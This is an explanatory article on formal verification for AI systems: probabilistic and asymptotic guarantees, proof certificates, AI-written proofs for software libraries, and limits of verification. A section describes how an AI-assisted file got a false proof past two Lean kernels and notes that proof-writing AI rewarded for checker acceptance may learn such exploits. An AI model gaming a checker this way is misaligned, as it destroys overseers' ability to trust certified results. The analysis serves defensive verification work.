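# Proof certificates, probabilistic bounds and asymptotic guarantees for AI systems

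## What is being certified, and the three forms a guarantee can take

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a system meets a written requirement. Chip makers and flight software developers have used it for decades, and over the past ten years or so computer scientists have applied it to neural networks and the machines those networks control. Some researchers now want it to become the safety standard for advanced AI. For AI systems, the guarantee is often weaker than a proof that nothing will go wrong. It may be an upper bound on the probability of failure, or only a proof that an estimate would converge to the correct value with unlimited computation.

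Interest in such guarantees comes from the limits of testing, since finding no failures may only mean that the testers looked in the wrong places. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Estimates of failure rates have limits too. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles on roads like those in the test. But this figure rests on the unstated assumption that other drivers will behave as they did during the test, and they may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. The paper proposes writing such assumptions down as a mathematical model and deriving the safety claim from it, and calls the resulting family of methods guaranteed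 safe AI.

### Specification, world model and verifier

A specification is a precise statement of which behaviour or outcome is acceptable, often with a permitted probability of violation. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. A verifier is a procedure that takes the system, the specification and the world model and returns a guarantee. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a synthesis of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A verifier answers only the first question, so it can show that a robot meets its specification even when that specification was badly chosen.

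Some specifications need no world model. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of local robustness, which requires a network's output to stay the same when its input changes by a small, bounded amount. A proof of local robustness concerns only the network as a function. A claim that a robot will injure nobody also requires an account of how the robot's movements affect the world around it. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish between input-output relations and input-outcome relations, and they seek guarantees about the second kind.

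Their Definition 3.1 sets three conditions. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee, which may be a "proof certificate, probabilistic bound, asymptotic guarantee, or other comparable assurance". The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too many possible effects rather than too few. The definition doesn't restrict how the AI system is built, so the system may be a black box.

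An appendix restates this formally, with four objects:

- A policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. This is the AI system.
- A world model m maps a state and an action to a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation.
- A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1.
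- A verifier V takes the same pair, computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and returns a subset of the interval from 0 to 1.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's answer falls within a range that somebody has declared permissible.

The second item uses a set of distributions because a single distribution describes a gamble with known odds, like a die, and the modeller may not know the odds, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. The set is meant to handle human behaviour. The model lists what a person might do without claiming to know how likely each act is, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for every act on the list. The third item sets limits of 0 and 1 so that a system can satisfy the specification completely and then have no reason to push further, whereas an open-ended score always leaves something to gain.

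ψ(π, m) is a mathematical fact about a policy π and a model m, whether or not anyone has worked it out, while V(π, m) is what somebody obtained by working on it. The kinds of guarantee differ in how V(π, m) relates to ψ(π, m).

### A delivery robot, solved exactly

For example, suppose a delivery robot crosses a building where people walk about. Its policy is fixed, so the policy and world model together reduce to four states and the probabilities of moving between them. From Clear, where nobody is close, the robot reaches its goal with probability 0.9 and moves to Near, where a person is close, with probability 0.1. From Near, it returns to Clear with probability 0.99 and collides with probability 0.01. The trip ends when the robot reaches its goal or collides. This system is a Markov chain because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

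Write *c* for the probability that a trip ends in a collision when the robot is in Clear, and *n* for the same probability when it is in Near. Then

c = 0.1 × n

n = 0.01 + 0.99 × c

Substituting the second equation into the first gives c = 0.001 + 0.099c, so 0.901c = 0.001 and c = 0.001/0.901, which is about 0.00111, or one trip in 901. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.01 gives only 0.001, because it leaves out the trips on which the robot comes near a person, gets away, and comes near a person again. The robot meets the specification "at most 0.002 per trip" but violates "at most 0.001", which it would appear to meet if those trips were left out.

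The same method works for any finite Markov chain. One first sets aside the states (here, Goal) that cannot lead to the bad outcome. The probabilities for the remaining states are then the only solution of a system of linear equations, with one equation per state. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) restates this standard theorem.

Now suppose nobody knows how people react to a robot at close quarters, so the world model allows any collision probability between 0.005 and 0.02 in Near. The risk per trip is then between 0.00056 and 0.00222. The verifier must use the highest value, which exceeds the specified limit of 0.002, so the robot fails even though it has not changed.

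A language model can take the place of the robot's controller. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model as the policy in a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with the choice of action left open in each state. Once the model has chosen an action in every state, the result is an ordinary Markov chain, and Storm, a program for checking such chains, computes the probability of reaching a given state. The method is restricted to memoryless policies, whose choices depend only on the present state and not on the conversation or earlier states.

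### Why a verifier seldom has the exact answer

One robot with four states can be checked by hand, but twenty such robots in one building have 4^20 joint states, about 1.1 trillion. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (2026) gives the example of N three-state processes, which have 3^N joint states, and doubts that any checking tool on a classical computer can escape this growth. The tool it presents reduces the computation by a constant factor, but the growth is still exponential. Neural networks are hard to check for a different reason. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) notes from earlier work that computing the exact share of inputs on which a network misbehaves is #P-complete, which puts it in a class of counting problems at least as hard as the NP-complete ones.

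Even when the equations fit into memory, a tool may not solve them exactly. Computing with exact fractions is slow, and *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reports that this limits such methods to relatively small models. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) reports that tools usually use value iteration because it is faster. This method starts with zero for every state and repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand sides of the equations to get new ones. Tools typically stop when two successive rounds differ by less than some tolerance.

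That stopping rule can badly underestimate a risk. Suppose a robot waits in a doorway and at each step has one chance in ten million of colliding, one in ten million of leaving safely, and otherwise keeps waiting. The two outcomes are equally likely, so half its trips end in a collision. Value iteration starts at 0 and moves to 0.0000001. With a tolerance of one in a million, it stops there and reports a negligible risk. The example is artificial, but *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) cites evidence that the problem also affects practical benchmarks. The paper's remedy is to also track the probability that the outcome is still undecided. For the delivery robot, after four rounds of leaving Clear and coming back, the accumulated collision probability is 0.00110977 and the probability of still being under way is 0.000096. The true collision probability must lie between the first number and the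 sum of the two, about 0.00121, which is enough to certify "at most 0.002" without the exact answer.

Researchers have taken a similar route with language models, whose possible outputs multiply with every word. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes a method that drops continuations below a probability threshold, checks the smaller remaining chain, and proves a limit on how much the pruning can change the result.

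### What each form of guarantee covers

A proof in the plain sense covers every behaviour that the world model allows. One can prove that the delivery robot never goes from Clear to a collision without passing through Near. This holds for infinitely many possible routes, since the robot may go back and forth any number of times. One cannot prove that the robot never collides, because in this model it sometimes does. A proof certificate is a proof in the form of a finite object that a simple program, called the checker, can check. The trust base is everything that must be right for the checked proof to mean what it seems to mean.

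A probabilistic bound covers all but a stated share of cases. If the probability of a collision is "at most 0.002 per trip", the bound allows an average of up to two collisions in a thousand trips, without identifying which trips. This exception causes problems when engineers combine components. The NSF workshop's report describes probabilistic guarantees as difficult to use in arguments about larger systems, especially when those systems combine AI components with conventional software that engineers verify in an all-or-nothing way.

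An asymptotic guarantee establishes only that something becomes true in the limit, as computation, data or training grows without end. If the delivery robot is simulated forever, the share of trips with a collision tends to 1/901, but this does not bound the share after ten thousand trips. Dalrymple and colleagues mention two kinds of convergence. In one, an *estimate* of the risk converges to the true risk, while the system stays as safe or as dangerous as it was. In the other, the *system* converges towards meeting its specification, so it may not meet it before the limit. A convergence rate is a formula for how far off the estimate or system can still be after a finite effort, and it extends the guarantee to the present as well as the limit.

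These forms overlap, because a proof certificate is a kind of evidence, and the claim it supports can be a probabilistic bound. The two equations above, for example, amount to a proof that the collision risk is at most 0.002. Guaranteed safe AI requires a quantifiable bound on the probability of failure, though it is often misread as requiring a failure rate of zero. Martinez Sune corrected this misreading in a comment on an online forum.

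*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had already sorted methods for neural networks along similar lines, into those that give deterministic guarantees (the property holds or it does not), one-sided bounds, converging upper and lower bounds, and statistical guarantees. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) added the sizes of network these methods could handle. One-sided bounds worked for networks with up to 10,000 hidden neurons, more than deterministic methods could manage, and only converging bounds and statistical guarantees were practical for networks with millions of neurons. The figures are three years old, but they show that weaker guarantees can be obtained for larger networks.

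### Sound, complete, and 95% confident

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every claim of its kind. For neural networks, Boetius and colleagues call an algorithm sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. The two properties are independent. A program that always answers "don't know" is sound but never settles a claim, while one that approves every claim is complete but accepts false ones.

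Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete. The verifier takes a range of inputs and calculates, operation by operation, a range that must contain the output. These output ranges tend to be too wide. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but the method treats the two occurrences of *x* as unrelated and returns the range from −1 to 1. It therefore cannot determine whether the result always exceeds −0.1. The verifier can resolve this by splitting the input range and repeating the calculation on each part. With sixteen equal parts, the output range for each part shrinks to ±0.0625, which proves the claim. Several of the leading network verifiers use this kind of splitting, known as branch and bound, to achieve completeness as well as soundness.

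Some verifiers give up a little soundness for speed. They draw random samples and return a bound that is correct with a probability chosen in advance, called the confidence level. Boetius and colleagues call these verifiers "probably sound". Suppose a hundred teams each simulate a batch of robot trips and apply a procedure with a confidence level of 95%. On average, at least 95 of them will get an upper bound above 1/901. The rest will get one that is too low, and no team can tell from its own batch whether its bound is correct. The 95% therefore describes the procedure over many repetitions, not the probability that this robot is safe or that a trip goes well. A result such as "at most 0.002, with 95% confidence" allows for two separate errors, since the robot may fail and the bound itself may be wrong. Where the stakes are high, Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds without the second kind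 of error, and their own algorithm computes such bounds.

### The eleven levels of verifier, and where the line falls

Dalrymple and colleagues arrange verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 by the strength of the guarantee each provides. The right-hand column of the table applies each level to the delivery robot.

| Level | What the verifier does | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | The maker vouches for it |
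| 1 | Ad hoc tests | An engineer watches some trips |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems | Every maker's robot runs the same fifty trips |
| 3 | Test templates with random contents, plus automated evaluations | Corridors, loads and passers-by vary at random |
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing: a tool picks new inputs in the light of earlier responses | The tool puts a simulated person wherever the robot last came closest |
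| 5 | White-box fuzzing: the tool also uses the system's internal states | The tool also tries to switch off whatever detects people |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran for ever | Simulated trips without end |
| 7 | Level 6 combined with white-box fuzzing | The same, starting with the likeliest trouble spots |
| 8 | Level 7 with a formula for how much is still uncovered at a given time | An estimate with a stated margin after a stated number of trips |
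| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure | "At most 0.002", and the true value is no higher |
| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The two equations above |

Level 9 includes the case where the verifier proves that the probability of failure is zero relative to the world model. The paper treats level 9 as sufficient for formal proofs, because nobody has to read the proof if a few hundred lines of trusted code can check it. The scale has no separate entry for a bound with a confidence level. Such a bound seems to belong at level 8, since it comes with a formula for the error after a finite number of samples.

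This scale is in tension with Definition 3.1, which accepts an asymptotic guarantee. The section on verifiers requires "a verifier at Level 8, 9, or 10" for strong guarantees. That excludes levels 6 and 7, the levels where a method converges at an unknown rate.

The two passages can be reconciled if "strong" marks out a better class within guaranteed safe AI, or if the definition tacitly means convergence with a rate. Martinez Sune's comment fits the second reading because it allows procedures that compute the bound with quantifiable convergence rates. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, the first author, Dalrymple (2024), sets a different boundary, counting levels 7 to 9 as guaranteed safe AI and accepting "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees" on condition that the method includes adversarial training. The plan includes level 6 as a tool for reasoning about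 the world model, not as a source of safety guarantees.

The stricter standard is easier to defend. If the true risk is 1/901, a procedure that reports zero for its first billion steps and 1/901 from then on converges to the truth, so it passes any test based only on the limit. Adversarial search makes it more likely that a serious failure is found early, but it doesn't give the user a figure for the risk of failures not yet found, which a quantitative guarantee must provide.

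The formal appendix comes close to settling the matter but does not. A footnote there allows a verifier that never terminates and keeps issuing better estimates, provided that each set it returns is contained in every later one. As printed, this condition allows the estimates to become less precise over time, so the reverse was presumably intended. With the inclusion reversed, if a sequence of nested closed intervals shrinks to the true value, every interval contains that value, and a user could stop at any time with a sound bound. That would be level 9 at every step, well above what the definition in the main text requires.

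## Proof certificates for software and the programs that check them

The two equations for the delivery robot are a proof that a reader can check in a minute. Proofs about real software can run to millions of lines, so people use a program to check them. This works because checking a proof is far simpler than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them and be certain, whoever supplied them.

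A fully written-out proof works the same way. Finding it may take an expert years, or an AI system thousands of failed attempts. To check it, a program goes through the lines in order and confirms that each follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The author of the proof therefore doesn't have to be trustworthy, and the work divides into four parts:

1. Somebody states a claim in a formal language, such as "this program meets this specification".
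2. A person, a solver or a language model searches for a proof.
3. The search produces a proof certificate with every step written out.
4. A small checker accepts or rejects the certificate.

If the checker is sound, a search that is faulty or designed to deceive wastes time but cannot get a false claim accepted. An untrusted AI system can therefore do the search. Letting it choose the claim as well is riskier, because it could pick one that is easy to prove but useless. If the search fails, the user learns little, since the claim may be false or may have a proof that the search missed.

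### A proof about a short program

Suppose the robot has to approach a waiting person and stop two floor tiles away. The variable *gap* holds the number of tiles between the robot and the person.

```
precondition:   gap is a whole number and gap ≥ 2
while gap > 2:
    invariant:  gap ≥ 2
    gap = gap − 1
postcondition:  gap = 2
```

The precondition must hold before the program starts, and the postcondition must hold when it ends. The loop invariant is a statement that is true before the first round of the loop and after every round. The proof consists of three small checks:

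- At the start, the precondition already includes the invariant.
- A round begins only if *gap* is greater than 2. Since *gap* is a whole number, it is then at least 3, so subtracting 1 leaves at least 2 and the invariant still holds.
- The loop ends only when *gap* is no greater than 2. The invariant rules out anything smaller, so *gap* equals 2.

A further argument shows that the loop does end: *gap* falls by 1 in each round and cannot fall below 2.

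These few lines cover every possible starting distance, while a test covers one. They also show that the proof depends on the distance being a whole number. If the sensor software supplied 2.5, the loop would subtract 1 and leave 1.5, so the robot would come too close. The second check fails for fractions, so the precondition has to specify whole numbers.

Finding the right invariant is the hard part, and the rest of the proof is arithmetic. The statement "*gap* ≥ 0" is also true throughout, but at the end it implies only that *gap* lies between 0 and 2.

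### Where certificates come from

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) bases a security mechanism on the difference between finding a proof and checking one. It lets a computer run machine code from an untrusted sender at full speed, without monitoring each step. The receiving computer publishes a safety policy, for example that the code may access only certain memory addresses. The sender supplies the code, its loop invariants and a proof. The receiver runs a small program over the code to compute a formula, the verification condition, whose truth implies that the code obeys the policy. For the loop above, the formula would join the three checks with "and". The receiver's checker then confirms that the sender's proof proves this formula.

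The receiver doesn't need to know who sent the code. If someone tampers with it, the receiver computes the formula from the altered code and checks the proof against that formula. The receiver rejects the code if the check fails, and if it passes, the altered code is also safe. Necula applied the method to packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs on incoming network messages. His filters ran faster than filters made safe by other techniques. The receiver still has to trust the program that computes the formula. If that program overlooks one kind of memory access, a valid proof doesn't show that those accesses are safe.

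Automated solvers can produce certificates without human help. A SAT solver determines whether any assignment of values to a formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. Engineers can encode "this circuit violates its specification" as such a formula. If the solver finds an assignment, it has found a bug, and anyone can confirm it by trying the assignment. A report that no assignment exists can't be checked this way, so modern solvers record their reasoning. For example, the conditions "a or b" and "a or not b" force a to be true whatever b is, while "not a or b" and "not a or not b" force it to be false. A record of those two steps certifies that no assignment satisfies all four conditions. Such records can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a problem about colouring whole numbers with a solver proof of about 200 terabytes.

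Proof assistants handle richer claims, such as those about loops, data structures or infinite sets. Two of the best known are Rocq, formerly called Coq, and Lean, which the Microsoft researcher Leonardo de Moura created more than a decade ago. Users can fill in routine steps with programs called tactics. In principle, a bug in a tactic can't cause a false claim to be accepted, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished, explicit proof and alone determines what counts as proved.

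Lean is also a programming language, so a programmer can write a program and its proof side by side. A slide presentation from Lean (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into Lean and proved the result correct. According to the blog kirancodes.me, ten AI agents did the work without human guidance. One of the main theorems about the new library, lean-zip, is that for any data and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original, provided that the original is no larger than the permitted output. A person can read this claim without reading its proof. But the claim would also hold for a "compressor" that left every file unchanged, and it doesn't cover files compressed by other programs.

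A certificate can also concern a single run of a program. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves that a particular language model generated a particular reply. An outside evaluator could use such a proof to check whether the model a company serves is the one that passed the tests. In the developers' trial on a model with 400 billion parameters, generating a reply with its proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as generating a reply normally. The checker needs only the proof and a 6.5 MB cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, not a copy of the model. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on ordinary processors. The certificate identifies the model but does not establish that the reply is true or harmless.

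### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

For decades, writing proofs took too much work for most software projects to use formal verification. In July 2025, the company behind category.xyz spent four person-weeks on a Rocq proof of one property of its blockchain, that every accepted transaction can pay its fees. The company now expects that AI agents could do more than 95% of such a proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a far larger effort. The AI company and Theorem, a program verification firm, used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. This Google project tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for crashes.

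The project took its specifications from those tests. A fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that accepts a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The test's writer intended that no string of bytes should crash the library, but a fuzzer can try only a small sample, since there are about 10^2408 different files of just a thousand bytes. Claude turned the tests into mathematical statements about all inputs up to a size limit, then wrote the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limit as 64 MB and the property as a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition in the code that programmers expect to be true whenever the program reaches it.

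Claude proved this for 239 entry points, and Rocq checked the proofs. The proofs concern the compiled machine code, so a compiler that mistranslates the source code cannot invalidate them.

When a proof attempt fails, the step that cannot be proved may point to a bug, as the second check did for a gap of 2.5. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report from РБК-Украина, says that hundreds of hidden errors were found and describes several that ordinary tests had missed for years. In one, a counter fell below zero during decompression, which could make the program write outside its memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination that fuzzers seldom reach. The report also describes a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude fixed the errors it found and wrote new proofs for the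 repaired code.

The proofs are far too long for people to read. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total in its title, while Alperen Keles, a critic of the field, puts it at a billion lines. The lower figure is about 750,000 lines per entry point. Some proofs in mathematics are now also too long to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean in November 2026. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

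Anthropic says its proofs cover only single-threaded, statically linked programs for RISC-V processors in a modelled Linux environment. A single-threaded program carries out one sequence of instructions at a time, so the proofs do not cover errors that arise when parallel sequences interfere with one another. A statically linked program has all the library code it uses in a single file. Most laptops and phones use other processors, so they run different machine code, compiled from the same source, to which the proofs do not directly apply.

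The property is also modest, since an image decoder that returned a black rectangle for every file would never crash. To prove that a decoder produces the right picture, someone has to define what the right picture is. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, gives this as one reason software is harder to verify than mathematics, where the rules have been settled for centuries.

An experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of how much the missing definitions matter. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow, often without crashing. In one method, the model attempted an informal correctness proof. It found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied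 the rule. Part of the improvement must come from the hint, because naming the broken rule also shows the model where to look. Few developers can supply such a hint for a bug they haven't discovered. This method didn't use a proof checker, so the result concerns finding bugs, not certifying their absence.

### What a checked proof still takes on trust

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people don't need to review a proof itself, but do need to review the definitions, the model of the machine and the checker. A person can inspect and confirm a bug that a test finds, but a proof's conclusion covers all cases, and a mistake in any of these trusted parts can invalidate it. Keles welcomes proofs about machine code because they reduce the number of parts that must be trusted. Many still remain, including a mathematical description of every processor instruction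 and of how Linux treats a running program. He wants people to name the properties that have been verified instead of speaking of "formally verified software".

Testers found two bugs in the lean-zip library after the agents had proved it correct, both in code that the proofs did not cover. One was in a part of the library that had no specification, and it let an attacker make the program unavailable. The other was a heap overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. It was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every running Lean program uses and that the proofs assume to be correct. The runtime plays no part in checking proofs, so the theorems about lean-zip still stood.

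A proof may also cover something different from the software in use. The fee property at category.xyz concerns a model of the blockchain, and the code can differ from that model. FlashProve's developers describe their protocol in a paper, prove it sound in Lean and run separate code for daily use. They say they do not guarantee that the three agree, so someone has to read the Lean statements to check. The developers also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which accepts only what the soundness theorem covers. It agreed with the fast C++ verifier on every test proof, but these tests do not prove that the two always agree.

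Users of AI-written proofs also need protection against a file that changes the claim without their noticing. Lean's developers recommend a tool named comparator for this. It takes the intended statement from a file the user trusts and confirms that the untrusted file proves that same statement without extra axioms. It also has the kernel recheck the proof outside the process that produced it, so comparator helps only if the kernel is correct.

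### How a false proof got past two Lean checkers

In July 2026 the kernel turned out to be wrong. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean file that looked like a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have believed this for almost a century, but nobody has proved it. Kumar's file contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and the kernel accepted it.

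De Moura's postmortem, which skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes at length, traces this to the way the kernel handled certain data types. In Lean a theorem is a type and its proof is a value of that type. The kernel's main job is therefore type checking, which means confirming that each expression has the type it should have. The error arose as follows:

1. Lean users define a data type by listing the ways to build its values. A family tree, for example, could consist of a name and a list of smaller family trees. The new type then occurs inside another type, the list.
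2. To deal with such nesting, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that replaces the nested part.
3. Some types have a phantom parameter, one that none of their stored contents mention. Phantom parameters vanished when the kernel generated the auxiliary type.
4. The kernel then checked only the auxiliary type, so it never looked at whatever stood in the vanished place.
5. Kumar's file had an ill-typed expression there. With its help the kernel could be led to accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true. Anything follows from a contradiction, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

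Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad expression. The file bypassed this check with a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean and can pass definitions directly to the kernel.

A second checker, nanoda, should have rejected the file. Nanoda is an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and it did examine the phantom parameter. But because of an unrelated fault, it failed to verify the name of a record's type when an expression extracted a field from the record. The ill-typed expression in the file was of this kind. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* describes it as an extraction meant for one type of record and applied to another. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and Bailey's project had fixed it, about a week before the Lean bug came to light, so a week-old copy of nanoda accepted the file but a current copy rejected it.

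On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. According to the release note from Lean (2026), the exploit worked even through comparator, because the kernel made the same mistake when it rechecked the proof. De Moura classifies the fault as a bug in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying logic.

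A search that aims at acceptance can get a bad proof past two checkers by combining one fault in the first with a different fault in the second, so the checkers' error rates can't be multiplied as if their errors were independent. With random, independent errors, two checkers that each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million would both accept the same one only once in a trillion. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both faults were found around the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

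AI systems have found other faults in the kernel. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and a release from Lean (2026) fixed it on 22 July. Exploiting it required a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect users of comparator. In September Lean (2026) announced a release fixing three soundness faults found through adversarial testing with AI. Those three may include Hulin's fault and the one behind the Collatz file. Researchers have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

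Other kernels are still useful if their methods are independent of the official kernel's. lean4lean shared the July fault because its author had carried over the official kernel's treatment of data types. Another soundness bug affected official versions up to 4.33.0, but kernels with their own method of constructing the relevant rule rejected the bad file, according to Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*.

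An honest mathematician would rarely trigger one of these faults, since each requires a contrived construction. An AI system that learns to write proofs by trial and error is more likely to do so if its training rewards whatever the checker accepts, because an exploit then earns the same reward as a proof. Users should therefore treat an AI-written certificate as potentially hostile input and run it through several up-to-date checkers that share no code.

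### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

Even with a flawless kernel, a checked proof supports only the statement given to the checker. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI answered that it can. The company published a paper and a Lean proof, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

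In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written proof with its Lean version and found that they differ. For example, Lemma 8.6 of the written proof limits how rough the solution of an auxiliary equation can be, given the roughness of its input F, where roughness is measured by the size of derivatives. The lemma bounds the first *m* derivatives of the solution using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of F. The corresponding Lean theorem needs the first *m* + 5, so it is a weaker result that assumes more about F.

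The extra derivative comes from a different calculation. Both proofs split F into waves with frequencies *k* and add up their contributions. Solving the equation can magnify each wave by a factor of about |*k*|. The paper uses four extra derivatives, which make the waves shrink like |*k*|⁻⁴ before magnification and like |*k*|⁻³ after it. In two dimensions the number of waves with frequency near *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/*r*², which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and sums terms that shrink like |*k*|⁻⁴. This sum is also finite, but it gives a weaker estimate.

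A second difference is in a step towards showing that two solutions must be identical. The paper bounds an integral using only a local measure of the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean version also needs a measure of how fast that difference changes from place to place, and it reaches its bound through different inequalities. Neither bound can simply be converted into the other.

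Bastounis and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the way AI systems usually produce formal proofs. The system receives a correctly formalised theorem and a written proof, then revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. This procedure doesn't test whether the code follows the written argument. The researchers tried it with a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to translate this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which verified the theorem but not the written argument.

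The study accepts that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and it does not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Its examples concern intermediate results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, while OpenAI considers it possible that its models came up with two distinct proofs. The checker supports the main result, but readers cannot assume that it supports every lemma in the paper.

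For a mathematician, the gap means that the paper still needs ordinary review. In a safety report it could matter more. A manufacturer might claim that its delivery robot collides on at most 0.001 of trips and cite a Lean proof whose theorem gives a bound of 0.002. The file would pass every checker, and comparator would accept it too if its reference statement also had 0.002. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the English one. This is manageable when the theorem is a line or two long, as in lean-zip, but harder when the statement depends on a model of a processor or a building.

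### What no verifier can settle

Some limits would remain even with perfect software and unlimited time. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

A sound verifier for general programs must leave some of them undecided, as the robot example shows. Given any program P that doesn't touch the motors, we can write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, drives the robot into a wall. The new program violates "never drive into a wall" exactly when P finishes. A verifier that could settle this specification for all programs could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. The theorem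 doesn't apply to a computer with finite memory, because a verifier could in principle check all its states, but even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 states.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a different limit, based on how complicated an individual case is. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity, since a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and a safety policy together as one string x, and writes P(x) when the output complies with the policy. His theorem is that for any fixed sound proof system, once *n* is large enough, no proof exists of a statement of the form

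P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose, for contradiction, that such proofs exist for arbitrarily large *n*. Then a program can go through all possible proofs until it finds one of this form, and print the x in it. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes few digits to write down. If the fixed code takes 50,000 bits and *n* is one million, the whole program has about 50,020 bits. But it prints a string that supposedly has no description of a million bits or fewer, which is impossible.

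The theorem doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. It rules out proofs that a case is both compliant and complex, but a safety verifier has to prove only that it is compliant. Suppose the policy limits the robot's speed to one metre per second, and x contains a million digits of random sensor noise and a command to drive at half that speed. A verifier can prove compliance in one line by comparing the two speeds. It can't prove that the noise lacks a short description, but safety doesn't depend on that. The same holds for any policy that a program can check on a given output. The unprovable part is the statement about complexity, and Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that such statements can't be proved beyond some threshold.

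Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output, much as Necula's senders attached one to their code. The advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with his conclusion, because an AI system could not attach a proof of compliance if none existed in the verifier's system.

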